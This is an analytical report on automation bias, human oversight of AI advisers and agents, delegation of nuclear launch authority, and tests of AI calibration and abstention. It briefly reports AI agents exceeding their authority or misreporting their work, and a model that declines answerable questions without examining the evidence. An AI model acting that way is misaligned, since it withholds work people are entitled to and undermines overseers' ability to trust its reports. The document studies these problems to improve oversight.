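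Producing comparable figures for the Vincennes would require counting the suspicious aircraft that warships in the Gulf correctly left alone. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the area, so the number was probably large, but investigators didn't estimate it.

Investigators also depend on evidence that the armed forces control. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's initial public claims that the airliner was diving, outside its corridor, and flying faster than it really was. The ship's data recordings disproved those claims. Without them, the crew's sincere but mistaken memories might have become the official account.

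Even a good investigation can't predict which failure will cause the next accident. Iran argues in its report that its missile would not have hit the airliner if any one of four errors had been avoided, and the British board listed eight contributory factors for the Tornado. Correcting any one of these would prevent an exact repeat, but other combinations could still cause an accident. Hawley reports that tests of newer Patriot software still produce mistakes like those of 2003 when events depart from the script. The Army runs those tests with a known number of targets, so it could calculate the error rates that accident investigations don't provide, but Hawley gives no figures.

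## Laboratory experiments: people working with unreliable automation

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count successes as well as failures and control how often the machine is wrong. Volunteers usually do a detection or decision task, such as spotting enemy vehicles or reading X-rays, with and without an automated aid. The experimenters often don't tell the volunteers the aid's error rate, and may add a second task to keep them busy.

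People over-rely on an aid when they depend on it more than its accuracy justifies, and under-use it when they depend on it less than its accuracy justifies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of this research, notes that under-use often follows false alarms. Automation bias produces errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something the aid didn't flag.

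The two errors come from different habits, believing the aid when it sounds an alarm and relaxing when it is silent. Frequent false alarms weaken the first habit and misses weaken the second, so changing an alarm's threshold also changes how the crew behaves. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested professional controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. With imperfect automation their performance dropped significantly, and slightly more when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, though that difference was marginal.

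Wrong advice can also do more harm than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let volunteers get used to a decision aid that worked perfectly, then made it fail once. Accuracy fell much further when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis than when it gave none. This result favours aids that give no advice when their data look doubtful.

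### The 70% figure

In 2007 the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 experiments on diagnostic aids and compared each with unaided performance. The benefit of an aid rose roughly linearly with its reliability and was zero at about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, which suggests that they relied on the aid more then.

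People could avoid this loss by ignoring a bad aid, but they often don't. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect …*, a 2007 paper on alerts, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but below about 75% reliability they may still depend on it even when they would do better without it.

The 70% is an average over particular tasks. Let *u* be a person's accuracy without the aid and *r* the aid's reliability. Let *a* be the share of the person's own mistakes that correct advice repairs, and *c* the share of correct answers that the person gives up on seeing wrong advice. If the aid errs equally often on the questions the person gets right and wrong, it helps only if

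*r* / (1 − *r*) > *uc* / ((1 − *u*)*a*)

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured every quantity in this formula. They asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them the answer of an AI system named CORA with its cited sources and let them revise their own answers. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 35.4% of the cases where CORA was wrong. At these rates, the aid breaks even at a reliability of about 57%.

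A more skilled person needs a more reliable aid. Someone with the same habits who is right 95% of the time unaided would do worse with any aid less than about 91% reliable. Experts are probably better at resisting wrong advice than this assumes, but an air defence crew would be misusing the result if it treated 70% as a safe minimum for its own equipment.

### More automation, worse recoveries

Automation that does more of the work helps more while it functions and leaves people worse off when it stops. Eighteen experiments compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more at one stage of the work or takes over later stages as well. The pooled results are given as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance after a breakdown, when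 people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from assessing the situation (the classification link) to choosing the action (the recommendation link). Six of the experiments compared aids on either side of that boundary. Their rank correlation (tau) was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on only two of the six. A rank correlation also gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't use these results to predict how much worse recovery will be.

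Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in a simulated artillery task, in which 18 people decided which units should fire at which targets. One type of aid only organised the information, and three others recommended choices. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Correct advice made decisions faster. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came from an aid that recommended choices than from one that only organised information. At 60% there was no such difference, presumably because people had learned to check.

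A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such results to attention. People with several tasks look less at the one the machine is handling, and they have little reason to look if the machine has worked well. The review found the effect in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and found that simple practice didn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, and that it grows as advice becomes harder to check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions if correcting took extra effort.

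### Professionals given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments on trained people come from medicine. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results.

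| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After a wrong suggestion, very experienced readers made about a third fewer errors than inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than right. The study compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it doesn't show how the same readers would have graded those mammograms alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

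Other experiments give much smaller figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Part of the difference comes from the denominator researchers use. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 17 of the 48 cases where that could happen (35%), but in only 2% of all 736 decisions. The 35% is the better guide to what happens when a machine's data are degraded, because wrong advice is then common. Under time pressure, the pathologists' bias had more severe effects but was not found to be more frequent, possibly because there were too few cases to detect a change.

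Some over-reliance on automation may be over-reliance on advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whatever the label.

People who know a little about AI may be more swayed by its advice than those who know the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person answered, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then switch. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a little background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence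 among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology.

The experiment's recommendations were right or wrong at random, so switching was no better than staying, and the results measure how willing people were to switch, not how often they made mistakes. The volunteers were also close to guessing. In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct out of five on a question with two possible answers. The curve may therefore be a better guide to officials who get AI advice on unfamiliar subjects than to trained aircraft spotters, who have much more skill to weigh against a machine's advice.

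### People and machines together

A person in the loop is useful if the pair does better than the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared pairs with people and machines working alone, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, pairs did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. For decisions among fixed options, that second gap was 0.27.

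The pair outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two (effect size +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design for each task, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55% and the pair with 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

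Trials with newer language models mostly fit the first case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians working with the AI didn't reliably beat the AI alone. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians who used it in 82.6%, calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts.

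For routine cases with good data, these comparisons often support removing people. But every one of them depends on how accurate the AI was on the experimenters' data. If its sensors degrade until it is less accurate than the officer, the situation resembles the bird task rather than the hotel-review task, and the person who used to lower average accuracy now raises it. An average taken over good data gives almost no weight to the cases where a person is most needed. To help, the person has to recognise that the AI has become less accurate.

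### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, so the person reviews the whole work instead of a single answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing this. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied substantially. A log of a supervisor's checks or a supervisor's stated confidence is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight.

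In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. Users thought that the failures they rated more severe were also harder to notice. People who had met a failure before rated it easier to notice than people who hadn't, but this may be because people can only report failures they noticed.

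Supervision also takes time, and systems with nearly the same accuracy can require different amounts of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. For people and system together to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

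### Which remedies worked

The most popular remedies have done little.

| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Explaining the AI's reasoning | No significant effect on average (Vaccaro and colleagues) |
| Showing the AI's confidence | No significant effect on average (Vaccaro and colleagues) |
| Citing sources | Physicians adopted more correct advice, but resisted less wrong advice when the sources seemed to support it (Chanda and colleagues) |
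| Answering before seeing the advice | Less over-reliance (*Trusting the Tool*), but physicians still gave up 35% of the right answers that wrong advice challenged (Chanda and colleagues) |
| Dividing the task in advance | A gain of 0.22 over the better of the two, too uncertain to count as an effect (three experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues) |

*AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the advice didn't prevent it. *Trusting the Tool* argues that explanations help when checking the machine's answer is easier than working out one's own. Pointing to a bird's wing markings to explain an identification meets that condition. A paragraph on why a radar track looks hostile probably doesn't if the officer has no other way to see the aircraft.

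Citations can help people judge an AI's answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer on about 80% of the questions that three physicians rated. CORA was right on 93% of those questions and 66% of the others, so it was sensible to trust supported answers. But when CORA was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so doubts about a case may have led them both to see support and to change their minds. Even so, an enemy who falsifies data would want to supply this kind of plausible support.

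Training alone did not fully protect people from faulty AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, as summarised by NEJM Clinician, reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower. Both groups had taken the course, so it may still have reduced the harm.

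*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer proposal from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a trial that tells physicians how accurate the model is in general and adds a colour-coded confidence rating for each case. This could direct their checking to the right cases when the data is good. With degraded data, a green rating on a wrong answer might do the same damage as a supportive citation.

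*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in a machine's output to see whether supervisors catch them. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, having supervisors work in shifts, and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the review. These are proposals, but a simple calculation suggests that planted errors could reveal when a supervisor has started to miss more. A supervisor who normally catches 90% of errors would catch six or fewer out of ten planted errors only about 1% of the time, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 60% would do so about 62% of the time.

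Planting an error in a nuclear warning system means showing a simulated attack on a live display, as happened by accident at NORAD in November 1979. Any such test would need a barrier to keep the false warning from reaching bomber crews.

### From the laboratory to the command post

Most of the classic experiments used students. Of the 18 on degrees of automation, all but four did, and the three with experts showed no different pattern. The studies of controllers and radiologists suggest that wrong advice harms professionals' performance too, though less. People may also behave differently at work than in a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying the AI's assessments into their notes, and a classifier could hardly tell the notes of assisted physicians from the others. The trial shows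 that the physicians didn't copy, but it planted no errors, so it doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake.

The rarity of failures is a bigger obstacle. If an aid fails once in 1,000 trials, only about 18% of volunteers would see a failure in a session of 200, so experimenters raise the failure rate. A person who meets 12 errors in 40 cases has far more reason to become suspicious than an officer whose equipment has worked for years, so in this respect laboratory experiments probably understate the danger of trusting a faulty aid.

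For false alarms, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The 70% figure counts every judgement an aid makes, and in nuclear warning nearly all of these are correct reports that nothing is happening. The hypothetical sensor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is about 99.9% reliable by that measure, yet only about one in a thousand of its alarms is true. Officers who see false alarms every week learn to doubt them, as NORAD's did. Over-reliance is a greater danger when a fused, "high-confidence" warning appears once in a career, or when the screen shows no warning.

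Few experiments come close to testing the most important case, in which reliability falls without notice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while automation watched the engine gauges. Volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Variation kept them alert, but people using a warning system that works steadily and then degrades are more like the first group, at least until somebody notices. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when their aid dropped from 100% to 70% accuracy after ten cases. Even the most experienced accepted more than half of its wrong suggestions.

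People need feedback to notice that an aid has become unreliable. If an aid's reliability fell to 70% and its user learned the truth after every case, ten cases in a row without an error would happen only about 3% of the time. Someone who reads 40 scans a day would therefore notice by midday. NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, and at that rate ten cases would take almost four years. A Patriot crew in combat may never learn what it fired at, and the Air France 447 pilots had about four minutes to work out what was wrong.

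In most of these experiments, people also had good evidence to check the system's output against, such as the mammogram for a radiologist or another test run for a programmer. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment came closer to degraded information because its later rounds hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time to look. In the harder rounds, people switched their answers after AI advice more often, by about 3.5 percentage points. Relying on advice when one's own view is poor makes sense if the adviser still has good information. If one faulty feed supplies both the picture and the advice, answering before seeing the advice does not protect the officer, who reaches the same wrong conclusion as the machine and then takes its agreement as confirmation.

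## War games and survey experiments: who hands over authority, and how rivals react

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who work with automation chosen for them, governments choose their own, and their rivals react to the choice. Researchers have used war games to study when those in charge of a nuclear force hand over launch authority, and survey experiments to study whether a rival who learns of it becomes more willing to back down.

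### A game about vulnerable command links

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game played by 580 people in 115 teams. The players included naval officers, officials, weapons-laboratory staff, technologists and students, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the low-intensity scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region, claims the region as its own and hints at using nuclear weapons to keep it. In the high-intensity scenario, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams chose from 16 listed actions and wrote a plan, and each player then answered a survey.

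The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could cut the rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces. Some learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. Some had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, low-intensity scenario | Cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command, high-intensity scenario | Nuclear use, high-intensity scenario |
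|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30%, pooled with the row below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30%, pooled with the row above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the low-intensity scenario. In the high-intensity one, nine of 97 teams did (9%), and all nine had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 500 chance that all nine came from the half of the teams that had it.

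Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They had described the weapon and the vulnerability to players in nearly the same words, with the same warnings about how long the effect would last. Yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. Many planned to repair the vulnerability, although they had been told that nobody knew how. About 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign to disable the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack.

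Many theorists had expected the opposite danger, that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. No team with only the vulnerability did so. In the surveys, 60% of the players on those teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use in the low-intensity scenario, and 48% said so in the high-intensity one. These answers are better evidence of restraint than the absence of strikes, since teams with neither the weapon nor the vulnerability didn't strike either. There were also few teams. Even if each vulnerable team had a 12% chance of striking first, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of two dozen teams did.

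### Giving the launch decision away

What the vulnerable teams did instead of striking matters more for delegation. Schneider and colleagues write that many of them planned to predelegate launch authority to lower commanders or to automate it, so that the rival could not stop them from retaliating by cutting one link. The paper quotes four such plans:

- One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its strategic forces, which the researchers read as a signal meant to deter the rival.
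- Another would take its command system to "an autonomous level".
- A third would authorise lower commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and would tell the rival so.
- A fourth would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

One player also wrote in a survey that the vulnerability encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command". The finding is based on these quotations. The published tables count nuclear alerts, nuclear attacks and cyberattacks, but not predelegation or automation. About 60 teams had the vulnerability, so four plans would be about 7% of them, and "many" presumably means more. Without a count for the teams that had no vulnerability, readers cannot separate its effect from that of the crisis itself.

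Eisenhower's instructions allowed a commander to strike Soviet territory only if a nuclear attack had actually occurred and the president was out of reach. The third team in the list replaced "and" with "or" in its plan. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 5% chance that command links fail for an innocent reason, and a 1% chance of a convincing but false report of a nuclear explosion. If the two are independent, an order that needs only one condition to be met permits a mistaken launch in about 6% of crises, compared with 0.05% for an order that needs both.

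The order would also be dangerous if it worked as written. More than four in five teams with the cyber weapon used it in the high-intensity scenario, and many players thought a cyberattack less escalatory than bombing. If their opponent had been a team with this standing order, that team's commanders would then have had permission to launch. They would have had valid authority and correct information, so the launch would have been neither an accident nor unauthorised.

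That encounter could not happen, because each team played alone. No consequences carried over from one scenario to the next, either. Schneider and colleagues chose this design so that they could compare teams directly, and they point out that many players planned several moves ahead anyway. But a team that announced a dead hand never saw a rival raise its alert level in response, and never had to live for years with submarine captains who could fire on their own. Players may also find it easier to give up control when they know that nobody will die.

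The vulnerability was also extreme. The researchers say a single cyberattack could have this effect only on a highly centralised command system with few backups. They chose a worst case because, if it did not drive teams to strike first, a milder threat probably wouldn't either. But this choice weakens the result on predelegation, since a country with several independent command links has less reason to give authority away. The direction of the result is still believable, because the United States and the Soviet Union both made arrangements of this kind when they feared losing their leaders.

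### Distrust of data, and fear for the deterrent

The cyberattack in the game cut communications, but Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that an attack on the data would be more dangerous. In her account, modern early warning draws on many sensors, and software can discard a reading that disagrees with the rest, so corrupting one sensor achieves little. But the readings pass through a few large processing centres, which often serve conventional forces as well. Knocking out such a centre is hard, and many of the ways to do it would have only brief effects. Feeding it false data is more likely to succeed, and operators who don't understand how the software reaches its results may then distrust everything it shows them.

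On this account, falsified data can do harm even if nobody believes them. Leaders who fear that an enemy could blind them may put forces on alert and predelegate authority to the units that hold the weapons. Schneider argues that even a cyberattack that slightly degrades a weapon or command post could then lead to nuclear use that no leader chose. She proposes spreading processing over several centres and keeping manual backups, which costs money and reduces speed. By her own reasoning, a more complex network also creates more ways for an accident to happen, though it gives an enemy less reason to strike first.

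This argument is theoretical, and its least tested step is from distrust to predelegation. Schneider herself notes that people in the war game and in the Cold War false alarms reacted to doubtful information with caution. Distrust could still lead to predelegation, because even if officers hold fire on a doubtful warning, a government that distrusts its warning system may delegate authority before the next crisis.

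Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, predicts that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the more likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. This fits the game, in which the vulnerable teams had lost that confidence. He adds that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too new for an empirical test.

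### Giving up control to make a threat believable

Three of the four teams also wanted the rival to know they had delegated. This is a separate reason to delegate, and it would apply even if the machine or lower commander made worse decisions than the leader.

A country that threatens another nuclear power with a nuclear strike has trouble being believed, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other is watching can no longer swerve and will probably win. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this to automated launch. A computer does not take into account that a launch would be ruinous unless its programmers make it do so, so a leader who hands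 it the decision can no longer back down.

Suppose the target would lose 1 by giving in and 100 in a nuclear strike. If it thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the leader would fire, its expected loss from defying the threat is 0.5, so it should stand firm. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine would fire, its expected loss is 50, so it should give in.

This reverses the usual advice from principal-agent models, in which a principal does best with an agent whose preferences are close to its own. Here the leader gains from an agent that would fire when the leader would not. Features that make delegation safer, such as a veto, a recall or a rule that returns doubtful cases to a person, weaken the threat because they let the leader back down. Better sensors add little to the threat as long as the target believes the machine will fire.

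### Testing the threat on voters and members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

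Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Members of the public then read one of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries, while MPs read both in random order. In one, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

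In the first public sample, an explicit threat raised the share who thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, from 35% to 56%, and reduced support for crossing it from 54% to 45%. The extra effect of automation was less consistent.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Significantly higher | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
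| Willingness to give in | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Higher, but not significant | Higher: support for crossing the line fell about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO does not cross the line | Up more than 13 points | Significantly higher | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The second public experiment omitted a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In that version, automation had no significant effect on people's willingness to give in. This result would follow from the steering-wheel argument if people suspected that Putin could still override the machine, but the difference between the two samples could also be due to chance.

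The MPs' answers are odder, because they became more willing to give in to an automated threat without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have expected voters to forgive them for backing down to an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation has been tested. The nine-point difference also represents only about ten of the 117 MPs.

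The public expected more accidents from automation, but the MPs did not, perhaps because they have more faith in the testing that would precede such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident might push a target to give in. It would do so only if giving in made an accident less likely, for example by ending the crisis sooner. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about as much when NATO stayed behind the line as when it crossed it. Automation therefore didn't increase the added danger of crossing, and a respondent who weighed only that danger would have had no new reason to back down.

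The threat also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first sample, explicit threats of either kind made people see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to these effects.

### Would a bluff do as well?

The scenario told respondents that the machine was switched on, but a real government would have to take Russia's word for it or rely on spies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) raised this objection to their own findings a year later in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. No state would show a rival the source code of its launch system, since the rival might find a weakness in it. Leaders are also reluctant to give up personal control, so a rival has grounds for doubt. If claims of automation bring leverage, a state can claim to have automated its system while keeping a human in charge, and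 so avoid the risk of an accident.

They reply that recent advances in AI make the claim technically plausible, and that a leader who is losing a war, or an autocrat who distrusts the army, might seem desperate enough to do it. They add that a public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, since a state caught bluffing will be believed less the next time. Spies or intercepted messages might also show whether the claim is true, and a target may back down even if it only half believes it.

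Most of these replies would help a bluffer as much as an honest leader. A desperate autocrat can bluff, and reputation matters only if somebody exposes the lie. Intelligence is the only item on the list that could distinguish a real system from a pretended one, and it may fail to, since former Soviet officials still contradicted one another about Perimeter after the Cold War. Partial belief also shrinks the effect. If a target gives the claim a one in four chance of being true and its fear rises in proportion, the 12-point effect in the first sample falls to about three points.

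States that want to coerce rivals therefore have more reason to claim they have an automated system than to build one. One team's plan in the war game may have been such a bluff, since the team put the word "announce" in quotation marks. States that fear losing their leaders in a first strike have more reason to build a real system, because one meant to guarantee retaliation has to work whether or not the enemy believes in it. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate after a first strike, which would give them less defensive reason to automate. They also favour a treaty against automated launch, but concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

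Bluffing about automation makes genuine automated systems more dangerous. If enough states falsely claim to have automated their launch decisions, a rival has good reason to dismiss the next claim and may send its aircraft across the line, expecting a person on the other side to hesitate. If the claim is true, the machine launches, and the state that built it has taken on the whole risk of automation without gaining any leverage.

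## Tests of AI systems given missing, altered or false data

Software that automates part of a launch decision needs to detect when its information is unreliable. An AI adviser needs the same ability, because an officer with no other source of information has little basis for correcting it. Researchers test for this by removing, altering or forging the data a system receives and recording whether it still answers.

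### Calibration and the rule for handing over

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the radar tracks it labels "hostile, 90%" should be hostile. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, imagine an official whose AI system puts the chance of a missile launch at 94% but cannot show how it got there. The weight the official should give that number depends on how often such numbers have been right on data of similar quality.

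Deferral uses confidence to settle who decides each case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed the idea in 2018 under the name "learning to defer". Designers build such a rule in four steps:

1. They collect past cases with known outcomes, together with the system's answer, its confidence and a person's answer.
2. They estimate the system's expected loss on a new case, which is its chance of error multiplied by the cost of that error.
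3. They estimate the person's expected loss on the same kind of case and add the cost of the person's time.
4. The rule lets the system decide if its expected loss is lower, and otherwise hands the case over.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 radar tracks into hostile and friendly. It is 99% confident about 900 of them and 70% confident about the other 100, and it is calibrated on both groups. An officer with a separate source of information has a 90% chance of being right on each track. If all mistakes are equally serious and the officer's time is ignored, the rule sends the 100 less certain tracks to the officer. The system then makes about 9 mistakes and the officer about 10.

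If interference cuts the system's accuracy to 70% on every track but leaves its confidence unchanged, the rule still hands over only 100 tracks, and the system gets 270 of the remaining 900 wrong.

| Situation | Tracks the officer decides | Mistakes per 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | 100 | 19 |
| Interference, confidence unchanged | 100 | 280 |
| Interference, confidence falls to 70% | 1,000 | 100 |
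| The same, but the officer has time for only 200 tracks | 200 | 260 |

If the system's reported confidence stays the same when its data degrade, the officer and the system together do almost three times as badly as the officer would alone. Accurate confidence fixes this only if the officer can handle ten times the usual workload. An overloaded officer does hardly better than one whose system reports unchanged confidence.

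Designers could detect the overconfidence by also sending the officer a random sample of the tracks the system is sure about. With good data, the officer and the system would disagree on about 11% of them, mostly because of the officer's mistakes. After the interference, they would disagree on about 34%. In a sample of 50, that means about 17 disagreements instead of 5, if the officer's errors are unrelated to the system's.

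A model's confidence often falls less than its accuracy under distribution shift, when the data it meets in use differ from the data it was built on. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that the calibration of image classifiers got steadily worse as the images became more distorted.

A deferral rule can also learn to judge the conditions directly. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) trained a program to hand control of a simulated car to either a human or an autonomous driver. Fog, darkness or blocked sensors could impair one driver, both or neither. The program avoided a collision whenever one of the drivers was able to, and it prevented up to 26 avoidable collisions that occurred when control switched at random. Random switching is a weak baseline, and because the program learned from simulated collisions,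 designers can train such a rule only for faults they have thought to simulate.

### Missing and ambiguous information

Newer language models can often tell when relevant context is missing, although *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argued that language models cannot "know" this. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents with questions about changes in the land over four decades of satellite images. The evidence could not settle 12 of the questions, and each model tried those three times. Ten models correctly replied "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, Kimi K2.5 in 20, and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. Giving that reply was easier than in most real tasks because every question offered it as an option.

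Some models also abstained when an answer was available. On 41 questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 8.1%. In 123 attempts each, Astra gave 50 right answers and one wrong one, while Sol gave 88 right and 25 wrong. Astra's higher abstention rate is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, and the ratio is far higher for targeting or missile warning.

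But when Astra declined a question of this general type, it had usually stopped after two or three steps, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 such questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. An officer who reads "insufficient evidence" would need to know whether the system had examined the evidence.

AI models have more trouble detecting ambiguous instructions than missing objects. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that interpret images as robot controllers, using 6,069 image-instruction pairs. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object named in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. In the other ambiguous cases, they guessed. A military equivalent is a radar track that fits both a friendly jet and an enemy missile. The researchers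 suggest that extra reasoning may lead models to construct a plausible plan or a workaround when they should stop.

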